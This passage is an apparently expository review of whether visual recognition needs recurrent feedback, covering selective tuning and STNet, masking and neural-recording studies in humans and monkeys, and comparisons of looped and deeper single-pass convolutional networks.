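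3. **Downward tracing.** The inputs to the winning unit now compete with one another. Those from the square win, and the same competition takes place among their inputs, layer by layer, down towards the image.
4. **Suppression.** At each layer, the system suppresses the losing inputs around the winners, including those from the circle.
5. **Second upward pass.** The signals go up again. The colour units now receive red from the square with little or no blue from the circle.

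Tracing has to run downwards because each unit connects to many units in the layer above. An upward search that starts at the square and follows the strongest response at each layer can therefore end up at the wrong unit. Tracing down from the winning unit keeps the search among that unit's own inputs, which must include whatever excited it.

Every extra pass takes time, and Tsotsos doesn't think every task needs one. A single upward pass can detect or categorise an object that stands out from its background. Finding an object's exact position, or telling apart two members of the same category, takes more than one upward pass, and searching a crowded scene may need the whole cycle several times. The theory therefore predicts that single-pass networks will have trouble with cluttered scenes and tasks that need fine detail, but not with every task.

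### Selective tuning in a deep network

*STNet* (Biparva and Tsotsos, 2017) added downward tracing to three convolutional networks, AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. All three were already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. After the upward pass, STNet switches on the output unit for one category and traces downward from it.

At each active unit, STNet multiplies each input by its connection weight to get that input's contribution. It then adds the positive contributions to the sum of the negative ones, largest first, until the total rises above zero. For example, if the contributions are 5, 3, 2 and −6, then −6 + 5 + 3 = 2, so STNet keeps the contributions of 5 and 3 and discards the contribution of 2.

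In convolutional layers, STNet then groups the remaining inputs into connected patches and keeps only the one with the best score, which combines the patch's size with the strength of its contributions. If the inputs that contributed 5 and 3 make up that patch, STNet divides each number by their sum and passes down 0.625 and 0.375 of the signal. It repeats this down to an early layer and draws a box around the positions that received enough signal.

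Biparva and Tsotsos tested the boxes on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the total area the two covered. With AlexNet, STNet got 40.3 per cent wrong, against 49.6 per cent for an earlier feedback method. With VGG-16, the figures were 40.1 and 40.2. With GoogLeNet, STNet got 38.6 per cent wrong, while *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop (2016)*, another winner-take-all method related to selective tuning, got 38.7. The gain in accuracy was tiny except with AlexNet. The stronger result was that STNet activated less than 0.3 per cent of the downward network on average, while the earlier methods used all of it.

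However, the test leaves out the most important step for the second-glance hypothesis, because STNet traces the object's location but does not send the cleaned-up signal back up to classify the object again. The researchers also gave it the correct label to start from, whereas in the elephant experiment the detector's mistake was often the label itself.

STNet's downward trace sometimes led to a different object that often appeared alongside the target in the training photographs, because the network had learned to use that object as evidence for the label. A second upward pass restricted to that region would concentrate on the wrong object. Downward tracing can remove signals that the first pass did not rely on, but it can't separate the misleading signals from the useful ones among those that remain.

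### Could one pass be enough?

A feedforward network can avoid mixing up features by having units for combinations of them. A single "red and square" unit, for example, would tell the two pictures apart. Covering every combination would take far more units than covering the features separately. With five properties and ten possible values for each, the separate features need 50 detectors at each position, while all the combinations need 100,000. A network can instead learn only the combinations that are useful in its training images, but it may then do badly on unfamiliar ones.

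A network could also use location to tell which features belong together. If "red" and "square" both carry the label "left", they belong to the same object. Hann calls this a simple solution to the binding problem. The feature maps of a convolutional network and the tokens of a vision transformer both carry such labels. The small network at the start of this section failed only because its last layer discarded the positions.

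Treisman's evidence against this solution came from an experiment in which people had to identify a letter and say where it was. When they placed it more than one square from its true position, they still identified it correctly about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This suggests people can register a feature without knowing exactly where it is. A machine need not share this limitation, but it has a more serious difficulty with resolution. If a unit's receptive field covers both the square and the circle, you can't tell from the unit's position which of them is red.

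*Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* accepts that, away from the edges of the image, an upward pass mixes signals without destroying them. A system can therefore either clean up the signals before interpreting them, as selective tuning does, or learn to interpret the mixture. Work by Hung and colleagues supports the second option. They trained a simple classifier on the activity of small groups of neurons in IT, the last area of the ventral stream. From as little as 12.5 milliseconds of activity, it could read out an object's identity, category and rough position. Tsotsos replies that this works for simple images with a few separate objects but is unlikely to be enough for natural scenes. His objection is about how well decoders perform, so better training could weaken it.

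Paul Kube pointed out in 1991 that the problem underlying the complexity proof has efficient solutions under certain conditions. Tsotsos agreed, but replied that those solutions rely on operations with no counterpart in the brain and take times that don't match human performance. He also acknowledges that complexity theory doesn't normally rule out methods for being biologically implausible. His reply may hold for brains, but engineers can still use biologically implausible methods.

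We can also infer little about typical images from a worst-case result. Natural scenes are not arbitrary patterns, and Tsotsos himself says that even general knowledge, such as of their statistical regularities, can keep the search manageable. *The Search Image Hypothesis in Animal behavior* argues that many searches in nature are guided in this way, with animals looking for a particular target. The detector in the elephant experiment was similarly guided by its training, so the difficulty of searching for unknown patterns can't explain why it missed the elephant, though interference between features still could.

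## What does the brain do after the first pass?

Selective tuning assumes that a second upward pass is useful in the brain, but people recognise many objects so quickly that there may be no time for one.

In *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) flashed photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked people whether each contained an animal. About 150 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, electrical activity at the scalp already differed between photographs with animals and those without. In *A role for recurrent processing in object completion*, Tang, Buia and colleagues (2014) cite work on monkeys and people in which neural responses distinguished whole, isolated objects even sooner, within 100 milliseconds. Changes in an object's size or position did not slow these responses.

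*Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* estimates that signals take 80 to 100 milliseconds to reach IT and that people finish categorising an object at about 150 milliseconds. That leaves 50 to 70 milliseconds for any processing after the first pass. Attention signals from the frontal and parietal lobes are too slow to contribute, because they take at least 150 milliseconds to affect early visual areas. Feedback between neighbouring areas is much quicker, so it could still contribute in the time available.

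Core object recognition is the ability to identify an object at a glance despite changes in its position, size or rotation. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* describes feedforward models of this ability as the best available predictors of responses in visual areas V4 and IT. But it also points out that IT responses keep changing after the first signals arrive, even while the picture stays still.

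### Two modes of vision

In *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing*, Lamme and Roelfsema (2000) distinguished an initial feedforward sweep from the recurrent processing that follows. During the sweep, a neuron responds to whatever falls in its receptive field. Lateral and top-down signals then let its response also depend on the rest of the scene.

Suppose a square made of short lines tilted one way sits on a background of lines tilted the other way. A V1 neuron's receptive field covers only a few lines, so the neuron can't detect that they belong to a square. Yet after about 80 to 100 milliseconds, V1 neurons respond more strongly to lines inside the square than to lines in the background. *Early recurrent feedback* reports that this difference disappears after damage to the feedback from higher areas but remains when the viewer attends to something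 else.

The same review separates this local feedback, which starts at around 100 milliseconds, from attention signals, which mostly reach early visual areas after 200 to 300 milliseconds. Local feedback is involuntary, and researchers have recorded it even in anaesthetised animals, so it fits poorly with the 2018 description of a viewer who realises that a scene is confusing and decides to look again.

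The result of the first pass can still steer this feedback, as a second glance requires. In the review's example, a bicycle is hidden except for its wheels. The wheels activate some of the IT neurons that respond to bicycles. These neurons send signals back to earlier areas, where they excite neurons for features that usually accompany wheels, such as handlebars and a saddle. Those neurons in turn excite more of the bicycle neurons in IT, until the response resembles the one to a whole bicycle. All of this happens without any decision that a second look is necessary.

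This kind of completion could also go wrong. If the first pass mistakes a cat for a zebra, the feedback might fill in stripes.

### Interrupting the second phase

Researchers test whether recognition depends on the later phase by trying to interrupt it. In backward masking, they show a picture for a few hundredths of a second, followed in the same place by a mask, usually a meaningless pattern. *Early recurrent feedback* credits Lamme and Roelfsema with the standard explanation, which is that by the time higher areas send back signals about the picture, the lower areas are already processing the mask. The two sets of signals don't match, and the exchange between the areas breaks down. The first upward pass began before the mask appeared, so in theory the mask doesn't disrupt it.

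In *Beyond core object recognition*, Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019) acknowledge other explanations of why masking impairs recognition. Breitmeyer and Ganz proposed that the mask's signals travel along a fast channel and catch up with the picture's signals in a slower one. On that account, masking damages the feedforward pass itself. Macknik and Martinez-Conde proposed that neurons responding to the mask inhibit neurons responding to the picture. This would be recurrence, but it needs no feedback from higher areas. So the impairment alone can't show which connections matter. The mask's timing gives a hint, since a mask that follows quickly should disrupt fast local loops, while a later one should disrupt slower feedback.

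One experiment suggests that masking sometimes disrupts the first pass. In *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes*, Mohsenzadeh, Qin and colleagues (2018) showed 17 people streams of 11 pictures, each lasting 17 or 34 milliseconds. The sixth picture was a face or an object, and the pictures around it acted as masks. As people watched, the researchers used magnetoencephalography (MEG) to measure the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head.

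They analysed the recordings by decoding, a method used in most of the studies below. A simple classifier learns to use the pattern of brain activity at one moment to tell which of two pictures a person saw. If it succeeds on new trials, the activity at that moment contains information that distinguishes the two pictures. The table shows when this information peaked and when the activity most clearly separated faces from objects.

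| Time per picture | Individual pictures most distinct | Faces and objects most distinct |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ms | 121 ms | 136 ms |
| 34 ms | 100 ms | 169 ms |
| 17 ms | 96 ms | 197 ms |

Faster streams cut the first peak short, so the masks were already having an effect within 100 milliseconds. But the division into faces and objects took longer to appear in these streams. Mohsenzadeh and colleagues argue that a pure feedforward cascade would separate the categories at about the same time in every condition. They attribute the delay to recurrence, which has more processing to do when the evidence is poor.

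They also argue that recurrence affects even the earliest signals, because decoding first succeeded at 28 milliseconds when pictures were shown slowly and at 64 to 70 milliseconds in the fast streams. This argument is weaker, because each picture in the slow condition appeared alone, while in the streams it followed five others, whose lingering signals could have obscured its earliest ones.

Magnetic stimulation can interrupt processing without a second picture. In studies that *Early recurrent feedback* reviews, a magnetic pulse over V1 and V2 made people worse at deciding whether a picture contained an animal, even when it came 90 to 210 milliseconds after the picture. Thorpe and colleagues had used this kind of task to demonstrate the speed of visual processing. V1 apparently still matters after the first signals have reached IT. The pulses may instead have blocked slow feedforward signals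 from low-contrast parts of the picture, though this is unlikely for clear images, according to the review.

### Objects behind black circles

Rajaei and colleagues used masking to compare easy and hard recognition. Their pictures showed a camel, a deer, a car or a motorcycle, with black circles covering 0, 60 or 80 per cent of the object. In the uncovered pictures, the circles appeared beside the object, so their presence alone could not explain a difference. Each picture appeared for 34 milliseconds. On half the trials, it was followed by a blank screen for 17 milliseconds and then a mask, a rapidly changing texture, for 102 milliseconds.

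In MEG recordings from 15 people on trials without masks, decoding of uncovered objects first succeeded at 79 milliseconds, and decoding accuracy peaked at 139. For objects that were 60 per cent covered, decoding first succeeded at 123 milliseconds, and accuracy peaked at 199.

A weak signal can look like a late one, because it takes longer to rise above the noise. To check for this, Rajaei and colleagues trained a classifier on brain responses to uncovered objects and tested it on responses to covered ones, then did the reverse. If covering an object only weakened the signal, the classifier trained on uncovered objects should have transferred better, because its training signals were less noisy. They found no such asymmetry, and the patterns for covered objects matched those for uncovered ones but appeared later.

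The mask made no significant difference to decoding when the object was uncovered. When the object was 60 per cent covered, the mask removed the late peak, and decoding never rose significantly above chance. A separate group of 16 people named the category by pressing one of four keys, and the mask made them less accurate only when the objects were covered.

This is good evidence against the idea that the mask damages every picture equally. Recognition of uncovered objects may still involve some recurrence, because a small effect could go unnoticed in 15 people. The brain can also retain information that decoding fails to detect. Even without a mask, decoding failed for objects 80 per cent covered, yet people still categorised them better than chance.

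Rajaei and colleagues think the extra processing was mainly local, because it peaked at about 200 milliseconds, before long-range feedback becomes prominent. But they say feedback from more distant brain areas might be needed to recognize objects in natural scenes.

Tang and colleagues measured a similar delay using 1,699 electrodes that doctors had implanted inside the skulls of 18 people with epilepsy to locate the source of their seizures. The patients saw images of animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles for 150 milliseconds, either whole or through a few small, blurry windows. They named the right category on 95 per cent of trials with whole objects and 79 per cent with partial ones.

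In the main experiment, 22 electrodes responded selectively to both whole and partial objects. The selective response typically began at 155 milliseconds for whole objects, and 117 or 158 milliseconds later for partial ones, depending on the method of analysis. Partial objects had less contrast, and low contrast delays visual responses. When the researchers equalised contrast for six further patients, the delay fell to 73 or 93 milliseconds, so contrast may explain some of the delay but not all of it. The delay grew along the ventral stream. Eye movements were similar for whole and partial objects.

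In almost half of the pairs of partial images that produced a strong response, the two images shared less than 5 per cent of the object's area, so the responses at these electrodes didn't depend on a single fragment.

In separate tests, a mask at about 75 milliseconds impaired recognition of partial objects but not whole ones. Tang and colleagues also reported in *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (2018) that longer neural delays went with larger effects of masking. A delay alone could be idle time, but if interrupting it does the most harm where it is longest, the brain is probably using that time to recognise the object.

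Seeing an object behind a visible obstacle differs slightly from seeing it through windows, because the viewer can see where the missing parts are. Rajaei and colleagues suggest that this is why the delay they found, about 60 milliseconds, was shorter than the one Tang and colleagues found.

### Objects in plain view

In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025) tested whether masking changes the brain's response to clearly visible objects. Masking should have little effect if the brain uses recurrence only for hidden objects. They showed 24 photographs of everyday objects on natural backgrounds, each followed by a mask after either 17 or 600 milliseconds. Only the gap between photograph and mask differed between the two conditions.

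Thirty-one people took part in a session with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages at the scalp. In another session, 27 people viewed the photographs during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which shows where activity occurs but is too slow to follow its order. On a two-choice task during the EEG session, people were right about 79 per cent of the time with the early mask and 88 per cent with the late one.

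EEG decoding was modestly better with the late mask from 110 to 560 milliseconds. Xie and colleagues also trained a classifier on trials with one kind of mask and tested it on trials with the other. From 120 milliseconds onwards, this worked much less well than training and testing on the same kind of trial, and the gap was widest at about 200 milliseconds. So the activity distinguished the objects with either mask, but the pattern that did so changed considerably from one mask to the other.

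fMRI showed these changes in both early visual cortex and the lateral occipital complex, a region that responds strongly to objects. With the late mask, activity in this region more closely resembled that in the later layers of a convolutional network. The researchers conclude that recurrence shifts the region from features of medium complexity towards more abstract ones.

Their method depends on the early mask removing recurrence and changing nothing else. Pairing masks with photographs at random kept a mask from revealing the object that came before it, but the mask's own signals could still mix with those of the photograph, which might account for part of the change in pattern.

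People still did the task fairly well with the early mask, so a large change in neural activity accompanied a moderate drop in accuracy. Recurrence evidently contributes to ordinary vision, but the first pass seems to be enough for many simple decisions.

In *Recurrence is required to capture the representational dynamics of the human visual system* (2019), Kietzmann and colleagues used MEG to follow how activity in several regions of the ventral stream changed over the first 300 milliseconds, then trained networks to reproduce those changes. Recurrent networks did so better than feedforward networks with a similar number of parameters. However, networks with the same number of parameters can differ in computational depth, and a recurrent network produces a sequence of states by design. The result supports recurrence as a description of how the brain's activity unfolds, but it doesn't show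 that recognition would fail without it.

### What monkeys' brains do with hard images

Electrodes in monkeys allow more precise measurements. Kar and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, looked for images that monkeys and people recognised but single-pass networks got wrong. They compared these with images that the monkeys found equally easy and the networks also got right. In the monkeys' IT cortex, activity that could be used to identify the object appeared about 30 milliseconds later for the images that the networks got wrong.

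This result bears directly on the second-glance hypothesis because the images were chosen by the networks' failures. The brain takes longer on the images that a network gets wrong in a single pass. The delay is far too short for an eye movement, so the monkeys did not solve these images by looking at a second place.

One possible source of the extra signals is the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, an area low on the side of the frontal lobe that exchanges signals with V4 and IT. In *Dynamic representation of partially occluded objects in primate prefrontal and visual cortex*, Fyall, El-Shamayleh and colleagues (2017) recorded from this area while two monkeys compared shapes. The monkeys saw a complete shape and then a second one, sometimes partly hidden by dots, and moved their eyes to one of two targets to report whether the shapes were the same.

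Of 216 prefrontal neurons that responded to the second shape, 98 were sensitive to how much of it the dots covered, and 71 of those tended to respond more strongly as the dots covered more. Neurons in V4 initially responded most to uncovered shapes, but 30 of 85 had a second burst of activity, which was strongest when the dots hid a moderate part of the shape. Those neurons distinguished the partly hidden shapes better during that burst than before it.

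The order of the responses suggests a loop between V4 and the prefrontal cortex. The first V4 burst peaked at about 84 milliseconds, the prefrontal response at 157 and the second V4 burst at 214. A small computer model reproduced this sequence when its prefrontal units sent signals back to its V4 units, but the second burst disappeared when the researchers removed that feedback.

Fyall and colleagues recorded V4 and prefrontal cortex in separate sessions, so they could not follow a signal from one to the other on a single trial. They also could not completely rule out IT as the source. Most V4 neurons showed no second burst. Because each session used only two shapes, the prefrontal activity might have helped the monkeys choose between two known answers rather than recognise hidden objects in general.

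Kar and DiCarlo (2021) used a drug to silence part of this prefrontal area in monkeys while recording from IT. From about 150 milliseconds after an image appeared, IT activity contained less usable information about the object, and the monkeys made more errors on the images that IT normally takes longer to solve. This is some of the strongest evidence that the brain needs signals from outside the ventral stream to recognize objects in difficult images.

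*Early recurrent feedback* describes an experiment in which researchers temporarily switched off V5, a motion area, by cooling it. Neurons in V1, V2 and V3 then responded much less to moving bars, especially faint ones. This is causal evidence that higher areas can amplify weak signals in lower ones, although detecting a faint bar is much simpler than recognising an object.

### Is the first sweep really a single sweep?

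All of these studies compare an early phase with a later one. In *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026) question whether the early phase is a single event. They recorded from V1, V4 and IT at the same time in two monkeys, using up to 16 implanted grids of 64 electrodes. The monkeys simply looked at 1,000 photographs from 100 categories.

To estimate when V4 passes information to IT, the researchers compared two predictions of IT activity *Y* at time *t*. One uses only IT's own activity at an earlier moment, *d* milliseconds before. The other adds V4's activity *X* at that earlier moment:

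$$\hat{Y}_t = W\,Y_{t-d} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat{Y}_t = W_r\,Y_{t-d} + W_i\,X_{t-d}$$

The *W* terms are weights the researchers fit to the recordings. If the second prediction is more accurate, V4 held information at time *t* − *d* that had not yet appeared in IT.

Anthes and colleagues found two windows in which V4 activity predicted IT activity, whereas a single sweep should produce only one. V4 activity at 46 milliseconds predicted IT activity at 74, and V4 activity at around 80 predicted IT activity at around 120. The two windows also carried different information. The IT activity predicted from the first resembled the early layers of a convolutional network, and the activity predicted from the second resembled the late layers. Many studies average responses over 100 milliseconds, which would merge the two windows.

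The researchers then tested how well a decoder could identify the category from IT activity. With 100 categories, guessing would be right about 1 per cent of the time.

| Decoder | IT activity supplied to it | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Best single 10 ms window | 23.5 |
| Linear | Average from 70 to 170 ms | 24.6 |
| Recurrent network | Average from 70 to 170 ms | 25.4 |
| Recurrent network | 20 windows from 50 to 240 ms, shuffled during training | 30 |
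| Recurrent network | The same 20 windows, in order | 42.5 |

The recurrent decoder's greater power explains little of the gain, because it did barely better than the linear decoder when both received the average. Having more data doesn't explain most of the gain either, since shuffling the order of the windows reduced accuracy to 30 per cent. The way IT activity changes over time therefore contains a good deal of information about the category that no single snapshot does. However, the 20 windows extend to 240 milliseconds, well past what most researchers would call the first sweep.

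This evidence is correlational, as Anthes and colleagues say of their models of V4 and IT. V4 activity predicts later IT activity but may not cause it, because a third area could have driven both. The models also only predict IT from V4, so they don't measure feedback from IT to V4. Recurrence is probably why V4's signal changes 34 milliseconds later, but a mixture of fast and slow feedforward routes might produce a similar change. The decoder shows that the sequence contains information, but not that the rest of the monkey's brain uses it.

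### Feedback that checks a guess

Most of this work treats feedback as a way to strengthen or complete a weak signal. In the neuroscientist Li Zhaoping's theory, feedback is much closer to a second glance. She proposes that only a small part of the information in V1 reaches later areas, which use it to form an initial guess. These areas then query V1 for the details that would confirm or reject the guess. To save resources, the brain does this mainly for the centre of the visual field.

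*The dominance of feedback mechanisms for perception in the central visual field* (Zhaoping, 2026) tests the theory with an illusion. A black dot and a white dot sit close together on a grey background, and an imaginary line through them tilts clockwise. In peripheral vision, the pair appears to tilt anticlockwise.

The illusion arises because some V1 neurons respond to light in one part of their receptive field and to darkness in the part next to it. The mixed pair happens to excite a neuron of this kind that prefers anticlockwise tilts. Two white dots or two black dots with an anticlockwise tilt would excite it too. If only this neuron's response reaches later areas, there are three candidates:

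- a mixed pair, tilted clockwise
- two white dots, tilted anticlockwise
- two black dots, tilted anticlockwise

If all three are equally likely, anticlockwise is the more probable tilt, at two-thirds. But V1 also contains neurons that respond to the white pair or the black pair but not to the mixed one. When a feedback check shows that those neurons are not responding, only the mixed pair remains possible, and the viewer sees the correct tilt.

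The theory predicts that people should see the illusion in central vision too if a mask arrives before the query can work. Fifteen people viewed a patch of dot pairs for 10 to 100 milliseconds, then saw a mask and reported the tilt. With mixed pairs, they were right significantly less often than the 50 per cent expected from guessing at 10 milliseconds, but nearly always right at 100 milliseconds. With matching pairs, they were right about 60 per cent of the time even at 10 milliseconds.

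Scores below chance are more informative than the usual drop in accuracy under a mask. They show that people had a definite but wrong first impression, which longer viewing reversed. If the mask had only weakened the signal, people would have been guessing and scored near chance.

The experiment doesn't show that feedback made the correction. Slower feedforward signals from the other V1 neurons could have the same effect, and a mask could block those too. The patch was also 13 degrees wide, and Zhaoping did not track where people looked, so many of the dots lay well away from the centre of gaze. Independent anatomical evidence also supports the theory, since feedback from the ventral stream to V1 in marmosets is about ten times denser for the centre of vision than for the periphery.

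On this account, the brain makes only a rough guess about something odd at the edge of vision until the eyes move to it. That gives people a reason to look directly at whatever confuses them.

### From brains to networks

A network may not need loops to match human vision. A primate can't grow more visual areas to deal with a difficult picture, but an engineer can add layers that do the work of repeated loops. Rajaei and colleagues, who redrew a 152-layer feedforward network as five layers with loops, don't rule out that much deeper single-pass networks could handle covered objects. Kar and colleagues found that very deep single-pass networks predicted late IT activity better than shallower ones. The delays in the brain may therefore reflect a need for computational depth, which loops are one way to supply.

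Direct comparisons have not shown a clear advantage for recurrent networks, which contain loops. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* tested 15 networks on covered, cluttered and scrambled objects, and accuracy was more closely related to a network's size than to whether it was recurrent.

The brain studies also tested a different problem from the elephant experiment. Most of the hard pictures had parts missing, so the brain had to fill in what it could not see. The elephant was in full view, and the detector sometimes stopped detecting a cup or a book that nothing covered. To handle that scene, a system would have to keep the elephant's features out of its description of the cup. None of these experiments pasted an unexpected object into a scene and then masked the scene, so they don't show whether people would also miss the cup if the mask came early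 enough.

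## Do networks with loops do better than deeper single-pass networks?

Engineers can add loops to a network, remove them or replace them with extra layers, which allows a cleaner experiment than any on a monkey's brain. But loops also add connections and processing steps. If the network with loops performs better, either addition may be the reason, and a single-pass network can have both.

### Unrolling a small network

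Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, built a family of networks small enough that their parameters (trainable numbers) can be counted by hand. The simplest takes a 32 by 32 pixel picture of a digit and has two convolutional layers, each with 32 filters of 3 by 3, and a final layer that scores the ten possible digits. Each filter in the first layer has nine weights and a bias, so the layer has 320 parameters. Each filter in the second layer draws on all 32 feature maps from the first, so that layer has 32 × 32 × 9 weights and 32 biases, or 9,248 parameters. The final layer adds 330, for a total of 9,898.

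A lateral loop lets a convolutional layer also receive its own output from the previous time step. Adding one to each convolutional layer takes another 32 × 32 × 9 = 9,216 weights per loop and raises the total to 28,330. Spoerer and colleagues ran their looped networks for four steps, showing them the same picture at each step.

Unrolling this network means drawing its two layers four times, once for each step. The first layer's copy at step 1 receives only the picture. Its copy at step 2 receives the picture and the output of the step 1 copy, and so on. The drawing has eight layers, and no connection runs backwards. If all the copies of a layer have the same weights, the unrolled network gives exactly the same answer as the looped network.

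The looped network has a computational depth of six, because its longest chain of steps goes through the first layer four times, then the second layer, then the final one. Without loops, its depth is three.

| Network | Convolutional layers | Time steps | Parameters | Computational depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 2 | 1 | 9,898 | 3 |
| With lateral loops | 2 | 4 | 28,330 | 6 |
| Loops unrolled, copies share weights | 8 | 1 | 28,330 | 6 |
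| Loops unrolled, every copy has its own weights | 8 | 1 | 93,898 | 6 |
| Plain stack | 4 | 1 | 28,394 | 5 |
| Plain stack | 5 | 1 | 37,642 | 6 |

The unrolled network with separate weights can compute anything the looped one can compute in four steps, because its copies can all have the same weights. It can also compute functions the looped one can't, but it has more than three times as many parameters to store and train. With ten steps instead of four, the looped network would have a depth of 12 and still have 28,330 parameters.

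Loops save storage but not computation. One lateral update of the first layer takes about 9.4 million multiplications. The four steps together take about 46 million, compared with 2.7 million for the single pass.

A deeper single-pass network can compute anything that a network with a fixed number of loops can. The open questions are what resources each design needs, how easily it learns, and whether a flexible number of steps is useful.

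### The early case for loops

Spoerer and colleagues tested their networks on two kinds of crowded picture. In one, 10, 30 or 50 fragments of other digits partly covered a single digit. In the other, three, four or five digits overlapped, and the network had to identify them all. The researchers also tested the networks on handwritten digits with random noise added.

Some of the looped networks had lateral connections, some had a top-down connection from the second layer to the first, and some had both. Because loops add parameters, Spoerer and colleagues also built larger single-pass networks for comparison. The best of these used 5-by-5-pixel filters. The table shows the percentage of errors on the hardest version of each task, with computational depth counted as in the example above.

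| | Single pass | Single pass, larger filters | Top-down loop | Lateral loops | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 9,898 | 26,794 | 19,114 | 28,330 | 37,546 |
| Computational depth | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| One digit, 50 fragments | 75.63 | 29.58 | 17.01 | 11.13 | 9.32 |
| Five overlapping digits | 19.57 | 13.97 | 15.80 | 12.31 | 11.50 |
| Handwritten digit, heavy noise | 39.04 | 17.44 | 8.69 | 11.51 | 8.85 |

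On digits covered by fragments, the network with both kinds of loop made less than a third as many errors as the best single-pass network, which had larger filters. The single-pass network had still learned what digits look like. After training on heavily covered digits, it got only 0.34 per cent of uncovered ones wrong, fewer than any looped network did.

Every single-pass network in the study by Spoerer and colleagues had a depth of three, while the looped ones had six or nine, so the extra depth may explain some of their advantage. The researchers had expected loops not to help against random noise, since the best filter for a fixed feature stays the best when noise is added evenly, but loops helped there too. Improvement on every task fits a general benefit from extra processing better than a special ability to handle objects that cover one another.

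Ernst, Burwick and Triesch (2021), in *Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis*, added the missing comparison with a deeper single-pass network. That network had four convolutional layers and exactly as many parameters as the one with lateral loops. The first table lists it as the four-layer stack, with a depth of five against six for the looped network. In the images, other objects covered 20 to 80 per cent of the target.

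With depth nearly equal, loops helped on some tasks and not on others. When handwritten digits appeared at random positions, the deeper network got 33.8 per cent wrong, and the network with both kinds of loop got 24.5 per cent wrong. When the target was always in the centre, the deeper network did slightly better, with error rates of 16.0 against 17.3 per cent on digits and 19.9 against 21.2 per cent on 79 household objects. Ernst and colleagues suspect that it had learned which parts of a centred object usually stay visible, since the objects in front stood on the same imaginary floor and seldom hid the top.

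Their looped networks also produced an answer at every step, which shows what happened to the first guess. On roughly 80 per cent of test pictures, the first guess was right and the later steps strengthened it, while on the rest the later steps revised it. In one example, the network first read a partly covered 2 as a 5 and then corrected itself. Maps of the regions that contributed to the answer show these regions shrinking towards the target over the four steps, with the objects in front of it counting for less. This comes close to the second glance of the 2018 hypothesis, although the network runs the later steps on every picture, confusing or not.

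The same loops made the networks slow to change their answers. Ernst and colleagues showed them a digit that gradually turned into another, such as a 9 into a 4. The networks switched answers at a different frame depending on which digit came first, as people do when they watch ambiguous pictures change.

### Long contours

In 2018, Linsley and colleagues tested networks on a synthetic task that required them to follow a long contour across an image. Linsley, Kim and colleagues recall in *Recurrent Neural Circuits for Contour Detection* (2020) that a single layer with loops learned the task, while convolutional networks with orders of magnitude more weights did not.

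Loops suit contour tracing because it repeats one small operation, "continue the line from here". With 3 by 3 filters, a signal moves one position per layer or time step, so linking two points 100 positions apart takes about 100 separate layers, or about 100 steps of a loop that reuses one set of weights. Pooling shortens the distance but blurs the line. The distance problem is specific to convolution. A vision transformer compares distant patches in its first block, so the failure of convolutional networks is weak evidence about single-pass networks in general.

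Linsley and colleagues then tested the idea on photographs in 2020. They added lateral and top-down loops to a leading convolutional design and trained it to outline objects. The looped network did about as well as people and the best single-pass network when both networks trained on all the photographs and altered copies of them. Without the altered copies, it did better than the single-pass network, including when both trained on only 5 or 10 per cent of the photographs. Its outlines started coarse and settled on the edges of objects over eight steps.

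This is evidence about learnability, since the looped network learned more from few examples. It isn't clean evidence for loops alone, because the network also copied a circuit from the visual cortex in which neighbouring units first suppress and then strengthen one another, and that arrangement may matter more than the looping. The circuit made the network misjudge the tilt of a patch of stripes surrounded by differently tilted stripes, as people do. When the researchers trained the network out of this illusion, its outlines got worse.

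### Loops on ordinary photographs

Tasks involving digits and outlines are narrow. *Task-Driven Convolutional Recurrent Models of the Visual System* (Nayebi, Bear and colleagues, 2018) tested networks with loops on ImageNet, which has a thousand categories of photographs.

They first added standard recurrent units to a six-layer convolutional network. To test whether looping itself helped, they compared each network with a copy that had the same parameters but ran only long enough to use each parameter once. The full networks did not do substantially better than these copies. Making the single-pass network wider or deeper raised accuracy more than adding recurrent units did, and with fewer extra parameters.

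Nayebi and colleagues then designed a recurrent unit that did help. It combined gating, in which the stored state controls how much new input gets through, with bypassing, in which the input passes straight on at the first step, before there is any stored state. Starting from this unit, they ran a computer search through thousands of variants. More than 80 per cent of the initial random designs either scored no better than guessing or became numerically unstable. Most of the long-range feedback connections reduced accuracy, and only a few helped.

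On natural photographs, the best design with loops matched the accuracy of ResNet-34, a much deeper single-pass network, with about 75 per cent as many parameters. Finding that design took hundreds of specialised processors, and networks with loops were harder to train.

### Twenty-three networks and a pile of clothes

Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison so far in *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*. They point out that some earlier studies in favour of loops used single-pass networks that had never trained on covered objects, and that others compared networks of quite different designs.

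Kang and colleagues trained 23 networks on the same pictures. Each 50-by-50-pixel picture showed two greyscale items from a set of four: a T-shirt, a pullover, a bag and an ankle boot. One item covered 50 to 75 per cent of the other, and the network had to name both. For each design, the researchers tried 90 random combinations of training settings, then trained five networks with the best combination, so a poor choice of settings is unlikely to explain the results.

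Networks with loops did better than single-pass networks with the same number of layers. A control with the same layers and parameters as the looped networks, but run for only one step, did worse than all the looped and single-pass networks. Networks that ran for five steps clearly did better than those that ran for two. Extra steps add no parameters, so the number of parameters can't explain this gain.

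The researchers then built a single-pass network with twelve convolutional layers instead of three, each four times as wide. It beat most of the looped networks and came close to the best one, which ran for ten steps. Across all the designs, accuracy was only weakly related to the number of parameters but strongly related to computational depth, until accuracy levelled off at a depth of about eight.

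Forcing some layers of the deep network to share weights, as an unrolled loop would, slightly reduced its accuracy. Repeating the same operation was therefore no advantage in itself, and the deep network probably hadn't learned the same solution as a loop.

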